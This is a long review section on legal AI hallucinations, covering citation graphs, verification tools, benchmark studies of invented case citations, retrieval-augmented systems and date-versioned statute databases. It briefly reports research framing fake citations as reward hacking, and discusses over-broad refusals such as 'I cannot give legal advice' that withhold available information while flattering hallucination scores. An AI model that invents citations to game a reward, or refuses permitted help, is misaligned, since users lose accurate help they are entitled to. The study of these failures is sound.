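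New law is the most likely to be missing. When the tenant received notice on 10 August 2025, the 60-day version of section 12 was less than six weeks old, and few courts, if any, would have cited it. A graph that stored versions separately and drew them only from court decisions would probably contain the 30-day version and lack the current one. For statutes, a designer can avoid this by checking citations against the legislature's list of provisions instead of a citation graph.

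The formula uses a simplified picture of how people collect decisions. In practice, they usually download them by court or by year, and one decision adds several citations at once. Even so, when Ovcharov used the formula to predict the four models' scores on the sparse graph, the predictions were off by only 0.018 on average. He also calculated that the graph would need about 9.6 million records, some twenty times as many as the sparse graph had, for all four scores to come within 0.05 of their final values. That threshold applies to his questions and to Ukrainian law. He expects the problem to be worse in countries where lawyers mainly cite cases, because collections of cases have more gaps than collections of statutes, but he has not tested this.

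A very large graph can instead have too many entries. The dense graph has 356 nodes for articles of the Ukrainian Constitution, which has only 161 articles. Some of the extra nodes may come from typing errors in decisions or mistakes by the extraction program. An invented article number that happens to match one of these nodes would pass the check.

### What a missing entry can mean

Ovcharov looked into the four articles missing even from the dense graph. Two were invented: article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at 193, and article 1522 of a Civil Code that ends at 1308. A third, article 210 of the Labour Code, is in force, but no decision in the graph cites it.

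He could not classify the fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code. The code runs to Article 265, but no edition in the register of legislation contains Article 261. Articles 262 and 264 are also missing. Repealed articles would leave gaps like these because they have no text for a program to collect, but the register might also just be incomplete.

The Tenancy Act has no section 14. If a model cites section 14, it may have invented the section or learned it from a copy of the Act published before Parliament repealed that section. A tenant needs to know which, because a repealed section could still govern an old dispute.

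A lookup can also fail because the citation contains a typing error. Liu and colleagues' agent found more than ten mistakes by lawyers in the original briefs, such as "587 U.S. 460" for "567 U.S. 460". Programs make similar mistakes. GPT-5 once looked up page 608 of a volume and found nothing, because the case begins on page 599 and the lookup recognises only first pages.

A tool that labels all of these "invalid" throws away information that the user needs. It would do better to report what it found and where it looked:

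| Evidence | Likely meaning | What the tool should report |
|---|---|---|
| The number lies beyond the end of the code, or the cited page belongs to a different case | Fabrication or a typing error | "No such article: the code ends at 1308", with any close matches |
| An older edition contains the provision and the current one does not | Repeal | The date of repeal, the old text and any replacement |
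| Nothing matches, and the collection is known to have gaps | A real source that the collection lacks, or a fabrication | "Not found in this collection as of this date", with its coverage and other places to look |
| The sources conflict or are silent | Unknown | "Unresolved", with the possible explanations |

The LawNext reviewer partly disagrees. CiteCheck AI gave the same message for his Westlaw-only citations as for his invented ones, and he was content with that because he prefers too many warnings to too few. This makes sense for a lawyer who can quickly check each warning on Westlaw. But a tenant without a subscription may drop a citation to a good case, and anyone who sees ten false warnings for each true one may stop reading them.

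Bose argues that it is better to tell a legal aid worker openly that the system cannot verify a claim than to give them a confident invention. That is surely right, but his program's graph contains only 51 judgments, so it would reject nearly every real Indian decision, including all those of the High Courts. He does include this limit in the program's output, which is essential with so small a graph.

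### When silence reassures

Gaps cause false alarms when the database lists things that exist, but they make outdated material look current when it lists things that have been replaced.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet, not with law. They collected 48 pairs in which a new standard had replaced an old one and wrote answers that wrongly cited the old one. Models acting as judges saw the opening summaries and dates of both documents, with any direct mention of the replacement removed. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the pairs, the team had deleted the entry, so the record described the old standard as "in force". The judges caught this many of those 24 errors:

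| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges mostly followed the record rather than the evidence they were given. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. When warned that the record was incomplete, all the judges except Gemma caught most of the cases the record had made them miss. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a later document had updated but not replaced.

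A record of amendments that omitted the amendment of 1 July 2025 could mislead a judge about section 12 in the same way. The judge might accept "30 days" because the record lists no change, whereas without the record the judge might notice that the two versions give different periods. A tool should therefore report the limits of its data to the model that reads the result as well as to the user.

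### Who can afford a complete search

US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. According to Free Law Project (2026), CourtListener holds over nine million decisions from more than 2,000 courts. PACER, the federal courts' official system, charges by the page. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query.

The errors a person can find also depend on what they can pay for. A free lookup will catch most invented cases. Checking a page reference may require the page numbers that commercial publishers add, and checking whether a later court has overturned the case usually requires a paid citator. Hicks writes that Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it against examples of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer experts helped to label.

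Gaps in free databases mostly harm people without lawyers, because few of them subscribe to a paid one. As newer models cite less famous decisions, more of their real citations will probably be missing from free databases.

Canada has gone further towards open access. CanLII, a non-profit that belongs to the country's law societies, offers judgments from all Canadian courts for free, and its coverage is generally complete for decisions after 2001. So an Ontario tribunal could write in 2025 that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". A failed search is strong evidence of fabrication for a recent Canadian judgment, but barely any evidence for an American decision with only a Westlaw number.

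## Whether grounded systems invent less

The companies that run the big commercial legal databases also sell AI research tools that search them, and LexisNexis has advertised citations that are "hallucination-free". Whether such tools invent less than an ordinary chatbot depends on what the tester counts, which varies between studies.

### Four kinds of failure

A tester can count citations to authorities that do not exist, citations that do not support the answer, wrong answers, or answers that lack warrant. The answers below, all about the landlord's notice of 10 August 2025, fail in different ways. *Reed v Hale* is fictional, but the examples treat it as a real decision in which the tribunal said the notice period is 60 days. The decision does not bind any other court.

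| Answer | Cites something nonexistent | Citation does not support it | Wrong answer | Lacks warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60 days", citing *Marsh v Dunn* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "60 days", citing section 20 on rent increases | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "30 days", citing the old section 12 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "60 days", citing *Reed v Hale* as binding | No | No | No | Yes |

A citation lookup would catch only *Marsh v Dunn*, and an answer key only "30 days". The advertised claim about citations may be true in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

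Warrant is the broadest of the four measures because it covers whether the authority exists, whether it is relevant and current, what status it has, and whether it supports the claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz, in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, judge all of these in a particular legal context, including the jurisdiction, court, date and stage of the proceedings. They apply this test only to claims that could plausibly change what the user does, such as "Your landlord must give 60 days' notice" but not "notice periods vary".

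One of their examples closely resembles the tenant's problem with section 15. Someone who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The rule sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "30 days" that cites the ordinary rule passes checks that the rule exists and is relevant, but is wrong for this person.

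Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their labels on six questions. For each, they wrote three answers themselves: a standard rule with no conditions, a blanket refusal, and a careful answer that gave the rule with its conditions or corrected a mistake in the question. All 18 answers passed the checks for existence and relevance. But five of the six standard-rule answers lacked warrant, and all six refusals failed a separate test of suitability because a useful answer was possible. The pilot shows that people can apply the labels and that the labels distinguish errors that simpler checks miss. It can't show how often real systems make these errors, because no system wrote the answers.

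Labelling 250 questions would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert time, which is probably one reason most studies count something simpler.

### When there is no single right answer

Errors are hard to count when a question has no settled answer, such as whether a text message qualifies as written notice. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest that annotators label such questions "unsettled". A system then earns credit for reporting that the authorities conflict and loses it for presenting one side as settled law. A lawyer's new argument can also be warranted if the text states the current law accurately, presents the argument as an argument and does not hide contrary authority.

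This solution requires annotators to agree on which questions are unsettled. Some evidence suggests that legal experts can agree on broadly similar labels. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person relabel 48 responses using only their written instructions, and this person gave the same label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) 85.4% of the time. This level of agreement is high enough to tell a poor tool from a good one, but about one label in seven was in dispute, so a gap of two or three percentage points between tools means little.

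### How often models invent cases without help

Liu and colleagues counted invented cases in legal documents written by eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had at some point been the default for free users. They gave all eight the same 92 requests, modelled on real filings that contained fabrications, and checked more than 8,000 case citations against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

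The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. More obscure citations do not seem to explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases.

Newer versions also cite more cases per document, so even a low rate per citation can affect many documents. If each citation has the same chance *r* of being invented, independently of the others, then for a brief with 15 citations:

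chance of at least one invented case = 1 − (1 − *r*)^15

| Rate per citation | Chance that a 15-citation brief contains an invented case |
|---|---|
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 17% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 64% |
| 25% (early GPT-3.5) | 99% |

Invented citations probably cluster in some documents, which would lower these figures. But the calculation still shows why a rate per citation is not comparable to a rate per answer.

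Newer models have replaced all eight versions. In the tests described earlier, the latest Claude models invented almost no sections of Thai statutes, while even the strongest of 21 models did very badly at recalling case citations. The current baseline therefore depends heavily on the model and on whether the question calls for statutes or cases.

Studies that count every kind of wrong statement report much higher rates. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) summarises a comparison of three models on the same legal problems set in different cities. They hallucinated in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. For one Australian Residential Tenancies Act, the rate reached 100%. The three models included GPT-4o, which rarely invented a case in Liu and colleagues' test.

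The rate also depends on how researchers treat citations they cannot find. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports on 40,840 legal and academic citations written by language models. It classes 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. The unverifiable group includes every legal citation with no match in CourtListener. The fabrication rate would rise to 78.3% if these unverifiable citations were counted as fabricated, or to 66.4% if they were left out. Ovcharov's two citation graphs, discussed above, produced a similar gap from a single set of answers.

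### Commercial research tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI) and to GPT-4 with no access to outside sources. They registered the questions publicly before the test to avoid choosing ones that would make the tools look bad. Some came from bar exam practice papers, while others concerned recent changes in the law, contained a false premise or asked for a simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion.

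A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The hallucination rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, 33% for Westlaw's tool and, according to LLRX, 43% for GPT-4.

Many of the errors involved real sources. Lexis+ AI reported that Missouri makes it a crime to camp on state land without permission, citing the decision in which the state's Supreme Court had struck that law down. When the team asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case that another judge had decided. A citation lookup would have accepted both references because the cases exist.

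These 2024 results are out of date, and they don't establish how much of the improvement came from retrieval. The instructions for GPT-4 included "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which pushed it to answer when it might otherwise have declined. Westlaw's tool appears to have used GPT-4 too, so GPT-4's 43% against Westlaw's 33% is the study's closest comparison of one model with and without retrieval. But outsiders don't know which version Westlaw used or what instructions it received. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words to Lexis's 219, which gave them more room for a mistake.

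Commercial tools have changed a good deal since then, but they can still produce errors that reach a court. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the 2024 results come from older versions of the products. It also reports that in April 2026 a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared newer products by putting 200 research questions to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and practising lawyers. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) reports that large US law firms helped develop the questions, and that the scores covered accuracy, the validity of the supporting sources and whether the answer was fit to send to a client. According to LLRX, the legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT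 scored 80% and the lawyers scored 69%.

ChatGPT could search the web in this test, so it was also a grounded system. The result suggests that a good web search can match a specialised legal database on accuracy, but the test included no ungrounded system for comparison. The accuracy scores also don't measure how often the tools invented information, since an inaccurate answer may instead apply the wrong rule. Accuracy was about 14 points lower on questions that covered several jurisdictions, which were harder for all the tools.

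### A randomised trial

Most lawyers check and edit what a tool gives them, so the errors that matter most are those left in the finished work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors in a randomised trial with law students, run in October and early November 2024 (AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*).

The 127 students each completed six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or drafting a contract. They did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, and two with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The researchers randomised which tasks each student did with which tool.

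LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports a total of 3 hallucinations in the work students did with Vincent AI and 11 in the work they did with o1-preview. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations compared with working without AI. But o1-preview improved the depth of the students' legal analysis, and it improved the overall quality of their work more than Vincent AI did.

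If every student completed every task, each tool was used for 254 pieces of work, so hallucinations were rare with both. The counts are also too small to show reliably that the tools differ. If each of the 14 hallucinations had been equally likely to come from either tool, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would occur about 6% of the time.

The trial is good evidence that people can use a retrieval tool without adding much invented material to their work. It is weaker evidence about the effect of retrieval itself, because the tools also used different models and Vincent AI supplied ready-made prompts.

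### Changing the search but not the model

Researchers can control systems they build themselves more closely than commercial ones. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested four models, each with two search methods: BM25, which matches words, and E5, which compares embeddings. The 317 questions covered the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) in English and Luxembourg's Civil Code in French.

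Das and colleagues split every answer into claims. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it, and an answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one such claim. With BM25, GPT-5 made an average of 17.9 claims in each answer about the GDPR. Only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

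A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, half on each law. The team tested three of the models on these. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim:

| Model and search | GDPR, original questions | GDPR, new questions | Civil Code, original questions | Civil Code, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BM25 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 8.3 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5, E5 | 36.2 | 18.3 | 22.0 | 25.4 |
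| GPT-4, BM25 | 30.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4, E5 | 20.1 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 | 29.5 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, E5 | 48.3 | 25.4 | 32.1 | 33.8 |

Das and colleagues conclude that the new questions confirm the main trends. That is fair for Llama's weak performance, but GPT-5 with BM25, which had the best result on the original Civil Code questions, went from 8.3% to 33.8% and tied for second worst. The better search method for GPT-5 on the GDPR also changed, from BM25 to E5, though the gap on the new questions was only about three answers out of 71.

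Das and colleagues also report a strict rate that counts only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the ordinary rate, which counts unsupported claims as well, but for GPT-4 with E5 on the new GDPR questions, the strict rate is 18.3% and the ordinary rate is 4.2%. They took the two measures from different earlier methods, which may explain the mismatch. Even so, the mismatch makes small differences between systems hard to trust.

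Questions with a false premise were especially difficult. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. On the expert's 26 GDPR questions of this kind, between 11.5% and 53.9% of answers contained a hallucinated claim, depending on the system. Retrieval may not help much here, because no passage in the law mentions a requirement that does not exist, and the model has to infer from this absence that the premise is false.

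*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) also kept the model the same while changing the search. Butler and Butler wrote 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and split the state's Criminal Charge Book into 4,876 passages. They paired two language models with three embedding models. An answer counted as hallucinated if the retrieved passages did not support it, even if it was correct.

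| Embedding model | Right passage found | GPT-5.2 hallucinated | Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 3% | 5% |
| OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 13% | 4% |
| Google's Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 18% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 added much more unsupported material when the search did badly, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate changed little. This suggests that poor retrieval causes some inventions, and that models differ in how they respond when the right text is missing. In the tenancy example, a model that receives only the section on rent increases might give the notice period as "30 days" from memory, or it might report that the passages do not state it.

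Isaacus, Butler and Butler's company, makes Kanon 2 Embedder, which won this comparison. GPT-5.2 also graded all the answers, including its own. It scored its own answers lower on average than Gemini's, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but an independent test with other questions would be more convincing.

### The fall from 75% to under 40%

Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic AI for Legal AI-TRISM*, report a much larger improvement from a system called RASOR. A model writes a rationale for the question. The system then looks for passages that match the rationale and discards those that are irrelevant or contradictory. They say hallucinations fell from about 75% to under 40% on questions about commercial contracts.

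The 75% figure comes from SaulLM-52B, a large model trained on legal texts, while the lower figure comes from the much smaller Llama 8B with RASOR. A fairer comparison is with Contriever, an existing search model, which gave rates of 58% to 65%. RASOR therefore seems to have reduced the rate by about 20 points or somewhat more.

It is also doubtful that the "under 40%" figure measures invention. The team tested accuracy by exact match, so an answer of "sixty days" would fail if the expected answer were "60 days". RASOR matched the expected text 52% of the time with short passages and 64% with longer ones. If every mismatch counted as a hallucination, the rates would be 48% and 36%, and only the second is under 40%.

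This version of RASOR has no knowledge graph, although the paper's title includes the word "neurosymbolic". Tilwani and colleagues propose adding one later. The result is some evidence for choosing passages more carefully, but it doesn't show whether graphs help.

### Isolating the effect of a graph

The studies differ in nearly every respect:

| Study | Models or tools | Legal source | Compared with | What the researchers counted | Result |
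|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Eight ChatGPT versions | No documents supplied | Each other | Invented or misnamed cases, per citation | About 25% for early GPT-3.5, 1.23% for mid-2024 GPT-4o, 6.57% for GPT-5.1 |
| Magesh and colleagues | Three commercial tools | The vendors' databases | GPT-4 without retrieval | Answers with a false statement or a citation that does not support them | 17% to 33%, against 43% |
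| Vals AI, reported by LLRX | Three legal tools, ChatGPT | Legal databases; the web for ChatGPT | Lawyers | Accurate answers | 78% to 81%, against 69% |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Students with Vincent AI | Vincent AI's legal sources | Students with o1-preview or no AI | Hallucinations in finished work | 3 with Vincent AI, 11 with o1-preview |
| Das and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4, Mixtral, Llama | GDPR, Luxembourg's Civil Code | A different search method | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 8.3% to 48.3% on the original questions |
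| Butler and Butler | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Victoria's Criminal Charge Book | Different embedding models | Answers that the retrieved passages do not support | 3% to 18% |
| Tilwani and colleagues | Llama 8B with RASOR | Commercial contracts | Contriever; SaulLM-52B | Hallucinations, apparently judged by exact match | Under 40%, against 58% to 65% and 75% |

None of these studies can show whether a knowledge graph makes a model invent less. That would require the same model to answer the same questions with no retrieval, with plain retrieval and with graph retrieval. Otherwise, an improvement might come from a better model, stricter instructions or a better collection of texts. Das and colleagues, Butler and Butler, and Tilwani and colleagues each compared search methods with the same model, but none included a graph or tested that model without retrieval.

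Some of the graph studies described earlier, including those of CLAKG, LegalGraphRAG and TUSI, used the three-way design, but they measured accuracy and did not count inventions. The Ontario tenancy experiment counted invented citations, but it used no graph and changed the retrieval, instructions and training together.

In a test on the tenancy Act, one version of the system would answer without retrieved text, one would get the passages most similar to the question, and one would also follow the graph's edges from section 12 to section 15. The two retrieval versions should receive about the same amount of text, because graph retrieval often adds passages and a better result might otherwise come from the longer prompt rather than the edges.

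The test would also need far more questions than most of these studies used. Suppose plain retrieval produces hallucinations in 10% of answers and a graph reduces this to 7%. Researchers would need roughly 1,350 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could use somewhat fewer if they compared the versions question by question. With 100 questions, the same improvement would be three answers, which could easily be chance.

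### How refusals can flatter a system

A system can have a low hallucination rate and still give few accurate answers, because a refusal doesn't count as a hallucination. In the test by Magesh and colleagues, Ask Practical Law AI had a hallucination rate of about 17%, similar to that of Lexis+ AI. However, 62% of its responses were incomplete, meaning that it refused, gave irrelevant information or cited no source for a correct answer. Only 19% were accurate, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI.

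Leaving out the incomplete responses changes the comparison:

hallucination rate among complete answers = hallucinated ÷ (hallucinated + accurate)

About 21% of Lexis+ AI's complete answers (17 ÷ 82) contained something false or wrongly cited, compared with 47% of Ask Practical Law AI's (17 ÷ 36). Magesh and colleagues found that when Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool answered, their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

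The tool refused so often largely because it searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Refusing was often the right response to a question outside that collection. But a tenant needs to know both how often a system answers and how often its answers are wrong, and a single hallucination rate doesn't show both.

Citing less has a similar effect. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the basic version of the open model OLMo-2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its outputs, compared with 76% for the version trained to follow instructions. At most 5.3% of the basic version's outputs could therefore contain a fake citation. Counting fakes as a share of citations avoids this problem, but a system can improve that score by padding an answer with safe citations to famous cases.

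A refusal can also be too broad. A tenant may ask how much notice is required without saying when the landlord gave it. The reply "I cannot give legal advice" contains no error, but it withholds information the system has. Taranukhin and Shwartz would prefer the system to answer that the period is 30 days for notices given before 1 July 2025 and 60 days for those given from that date, and to ask when the landlord gave notice. They propose scoring whether a system answers, narrows the claim, asks a question, warns, abstains or corrects a false premise. Under their proposal, one response can do several of these at once.

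### How test data can flatter a system

Butler and Butler picked passages at random from the Criminal Charge Book and wrote a question for each, so every question had an answer in the collection that the system searched. This is a sensible way to test a search, but real users also ask about things the collection does not cover. GPT-5.2's behaviour after a failed search suggests that it would invent most on those questions.

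The models may also already know the test material. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search found the intended passage for only 52 of the 100 questions, but GPT-5.2 answered 76 correctly. It must have answered at least 24 without that passage, using either other passages or its memory. Counting only correct answers would credit retrieval for all 76. Butler and Butler avoid this by scoring groundedness separately.

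Fresh questions are a useful check on results like these, because a score can depend heavily on one set of questions. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the Civil Code, the rate rose from 8.3% to 33.8% on new questions. This may be because questions based on the text of a law share its wording, so a word-matching search can easily find the right article. That cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-4 with the same search did better on the new questions than on the old ones.

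Testing a legal assistant against its own database, the mistake Ovcharov avoided, can also hide outdated law. If the database has only the outdated 30-day version of section 12, the test will count "30 days" as correct. To expose such errors, the checker needs an independent source with its own record of dates. The test should also include questions that the tool's collection cannot answer, and give credit on those only if the tool reports that it found no suitable source.

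## Keeping the sources correct as the law changes

A test for outdated law requires a correct record of dates, which someone must continually maintain. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 21,040 versions of the 3,696 articles in France's main tax code, an average of nearly six per article. Test questions also need updating. *NitiBench+* reports that 2.3% of the citations in an earlier Thai benchmark were outdated two years later.

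### Changes that a stored text does not show

An amending Act usually states only the change. The Act that amended section 12 might read "In section 12, for '30' substitute '60'." A search for tenancy notice periods could easily miss this sentence, because it mentions neither tenancies nor notice. To work out the wording on a given date, somebody has to apply every earlier amendment in the right order.

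Many provisions also take effect after publication. Suppose the amendment to section 12 was published on 1 June 2025, a month before it came into force. A database that replaced the old text that day would give the wrong notice period throughout June.

A later law can repeal an earlier one tacitly, by being incompatible with it. If a new Housing Act required 90 days' notice for every home and did not mention section 12, lawyers might conclude that section 12 no longer applied. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that a program should never infer such a repeal silently. The program should either rely on an authority that has recognised the repeal or flag the question for a lawyer.

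Courts can change what a provision means without changing its words, so even a perfect copy of the text won't show the change. Brazil's constitution has guaranteed the presumption of innocence in the same words since 1988. In 1991, the Supreme Court held that a defendant could be sent to prison once an appeal court had upheld the conviction. In 2009 it required a final judgment first, in 2016 it returned to the 1991 rule, and in 2019 it restored the 2009 rule. In 2024 it allowed immediate imprisonment after a jury verdict.

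### A norm, its versions and the acts that change it

De Martim (2025), in *Graph RAG for Legal Norms*, had already proposed a knowledge graph that keeps a law separate from its successive texts. For the Tenancy Act, it would have these kinds of node:

| Node | Tenancy example |
|---|---|
| Norm | The Tenancy Act, whatever its wording at any moment |
| Component | Part 2 of the Act, and section 12 within it |
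| Temporal version | Section 12 with 30 days; section 12 with 60 days |
| Language version | The English text of each temporal version |
| Action | The amendment that ends the 30-day version and produces the 60-day version |

The program first splits the Act into its components. Section 12 remains the same component however often Parliament rewrites it. Each rewrite adds a dated temporal version, and the text is attached to the language version. The action node then connects the old version, the new version and the clause of the amending Act that ordered the change. Repeals and renumberings are actions too. A repealed section gets a version that records the repeal, so a user who asks about a repealed section 14 could learn what happened to it.

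Amending section 12 also changes the text of Part 2 and of the whole Act, so both need new versions. In de Martim's model, the new version of Part 2 points to the new section 12 and to the existing versions of the other sections, which avoids filling the graph with duplicates. To rebuild the Act as it stood on a given date, the program takes the latest version of each component up to that date.

Each action also has a short description in ordinary language, with its own embedding. The system can then match a question such as "When did the notice period change?" directly to the amendment. It can also put the description in the prompt beside section 12, so the model can explain when the 60-day period took effect and which Act introduced it.

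The date in a version's identifier can differ from the date the text took effect. One of de Martim's examples is the amendment that added housing to the social rights in Brazil's constitution. The new version's identifier carries the date 14 February 2000, but the text took effect on 15 February, when the amendment was published. A one-day gap rarely matters, but for section 12 the same kind of gap is a month, so a program has to choose versions by when they take effect, not by the dates in their identifiers.

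### When the rule applied and when the database recorded it

Valid time is the period in which a rule has legal effect. Recording time, which database specialists call transaction time, is the period in which a system holds a particular record of that rule. Suppose that a legal database loaded the amendment to section 12 on 20 July 2025, 19 days after it came into force. With both times stored, the database has three records:

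| Notice period | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 January 2015 | No end date | 1 January 2015 | 20 July 2025 |
| 30 days | 1 January 2015 | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 | Still held |
| 60 days | 1 July 2025 | No end date | 20 July 2025 | Still held |

A tenant who receives notice on 10 July and asks about it that day is wrongly told "30 days", because the database has only the first record. In September an auditor can look up which period applied on 10 July according to the current database, and the third record gives 60 days. The auditor can also look up which period the database showed for 10 July on that day, and the first record gives 30. The auditor can conclude that the model reproduced its source accurately but the source was out of date.

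For the notice of 10 August, the answer "30 days" must instead come from a fault in the search or in the model, because the database had by then held the 60-day rule for three weeks.

De Martim notes that legal information systems commonly store a single date and use it for both purposes. If that date were 20 July, the database would keep giving 30 days for a notice of 10 July, no matter how much later someone asked. A publisher can avoid this problem by loading an amendment as soon as it appears, along with the future date on which it takes effect. The French tax collection already includes articles that take effect as late as 2031.

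The record can sometimes change even when nobody was slow to update it. The US tax authority sets each year's amounts in documents called Revenue Procedures. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) gives an example from 2018. On 1 February 2018, the amounts for that tax year were those in a document from 2017. After a reform of the tax law, a document dated 5 March 2018 replaced them. Even a perfectly maintained database would therefore have given different figures for the same tax year in February and April. To explain the difference, the database must record both the tax year the figures apply to and the dates on which they were current.

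### Can a similarity search find the right version?

De Martim (2026) argues that even a better embedding model could not, in principle, determine whether a version of section 12 applies, because it would only measure textual resemblance more precisely. Whether a version applies depends on events such as its commencement or repeal, which leave no trace in its wording.

De Martim concludes that a system should determine a provision's validity from explicit records, using a small set of fixed functions such as "return this provision as it stood on this date". Letting a model write its own database queries is riskier because a query can run without an error and still leave out the condition that excludes repealed versions.

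There is some evidence that models themselves mistake a similar document for a replacement. In Shah and colleagues' test on internet standards, model judges that had no record of replacements sometimes flagged a document as replaced when a later one had only updated it. In every such case, the two documents had nearly identical titles.

The argument works against similarity search on its own. But a designer can simply add a date filter to an ordinary search, with no graph at all, and Cymbler and colleagues tested this. They wrote 209 questions about figures in the French tax code on particular dates. Their program searched for the five most relevant articles, then took the version of each that was in force on the date in the question. Eleven models answered, and an answer counted only if it had both the right article and the right figure:

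| What the model received | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| Five articles found by search, in the versions for that date | 98.3% |
| The right article in the right version | 99.1% |

The scores in the first two rows are low by design. The team had dropped every question that any model could answer from memory, and for all but one of the remaining questions, the current text did not contain the right figure. In 175 of the 209, the question also stated the article number. So the test can't measure how often outdated law misleads real users, but it shows that a date filter is enough for simple cases, where the question states a date and the answer is a figure in one article.

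### Harder questions about old and new law

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses 312 questions that read more like real disputes. In one, a German tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email ten days later. The objection is valid because an email has been enough since 1 January 2025. Before then, the objection had to be in writing and signed by hand.

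Their program extracted the date from the question and searched only the provisions in force on that date. The table gives the percentage of questions with a fully correct outcome. "New law" means amendments made after the model's training, and "old law" means cases that an earlier version of the law governs.

| Model and type of question | No documents | Web search | Date-filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|
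| ChatGPT-5.1, new law | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, new law | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, old law | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old law | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, old law | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 |

The first column probably understates what the models knew, because they had instructions to rely only on the legal texts provided, and this set-up provided none. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to answer 25 of the 113 questions about old law. Web search is the fairer baseline, and the date filter outperformed it for all five models.

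Many questions had a yes-or-no answer, so a model could be right by luck. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40% of the questions about new law but never gave fully correct reasoning. With the filter, its reasoning was fully correct in about half its answers.

Web search was weakest on older law. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.20 to 0.24 lower for cases before November 2014 than for later ones, presumably because web pages mostly show the current text. Even with the filter, questions that needed old versions of some provisions and current versions of others were harder. On these, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's answers that applied the right versions throughout fell from 73.5% to 52.4%.

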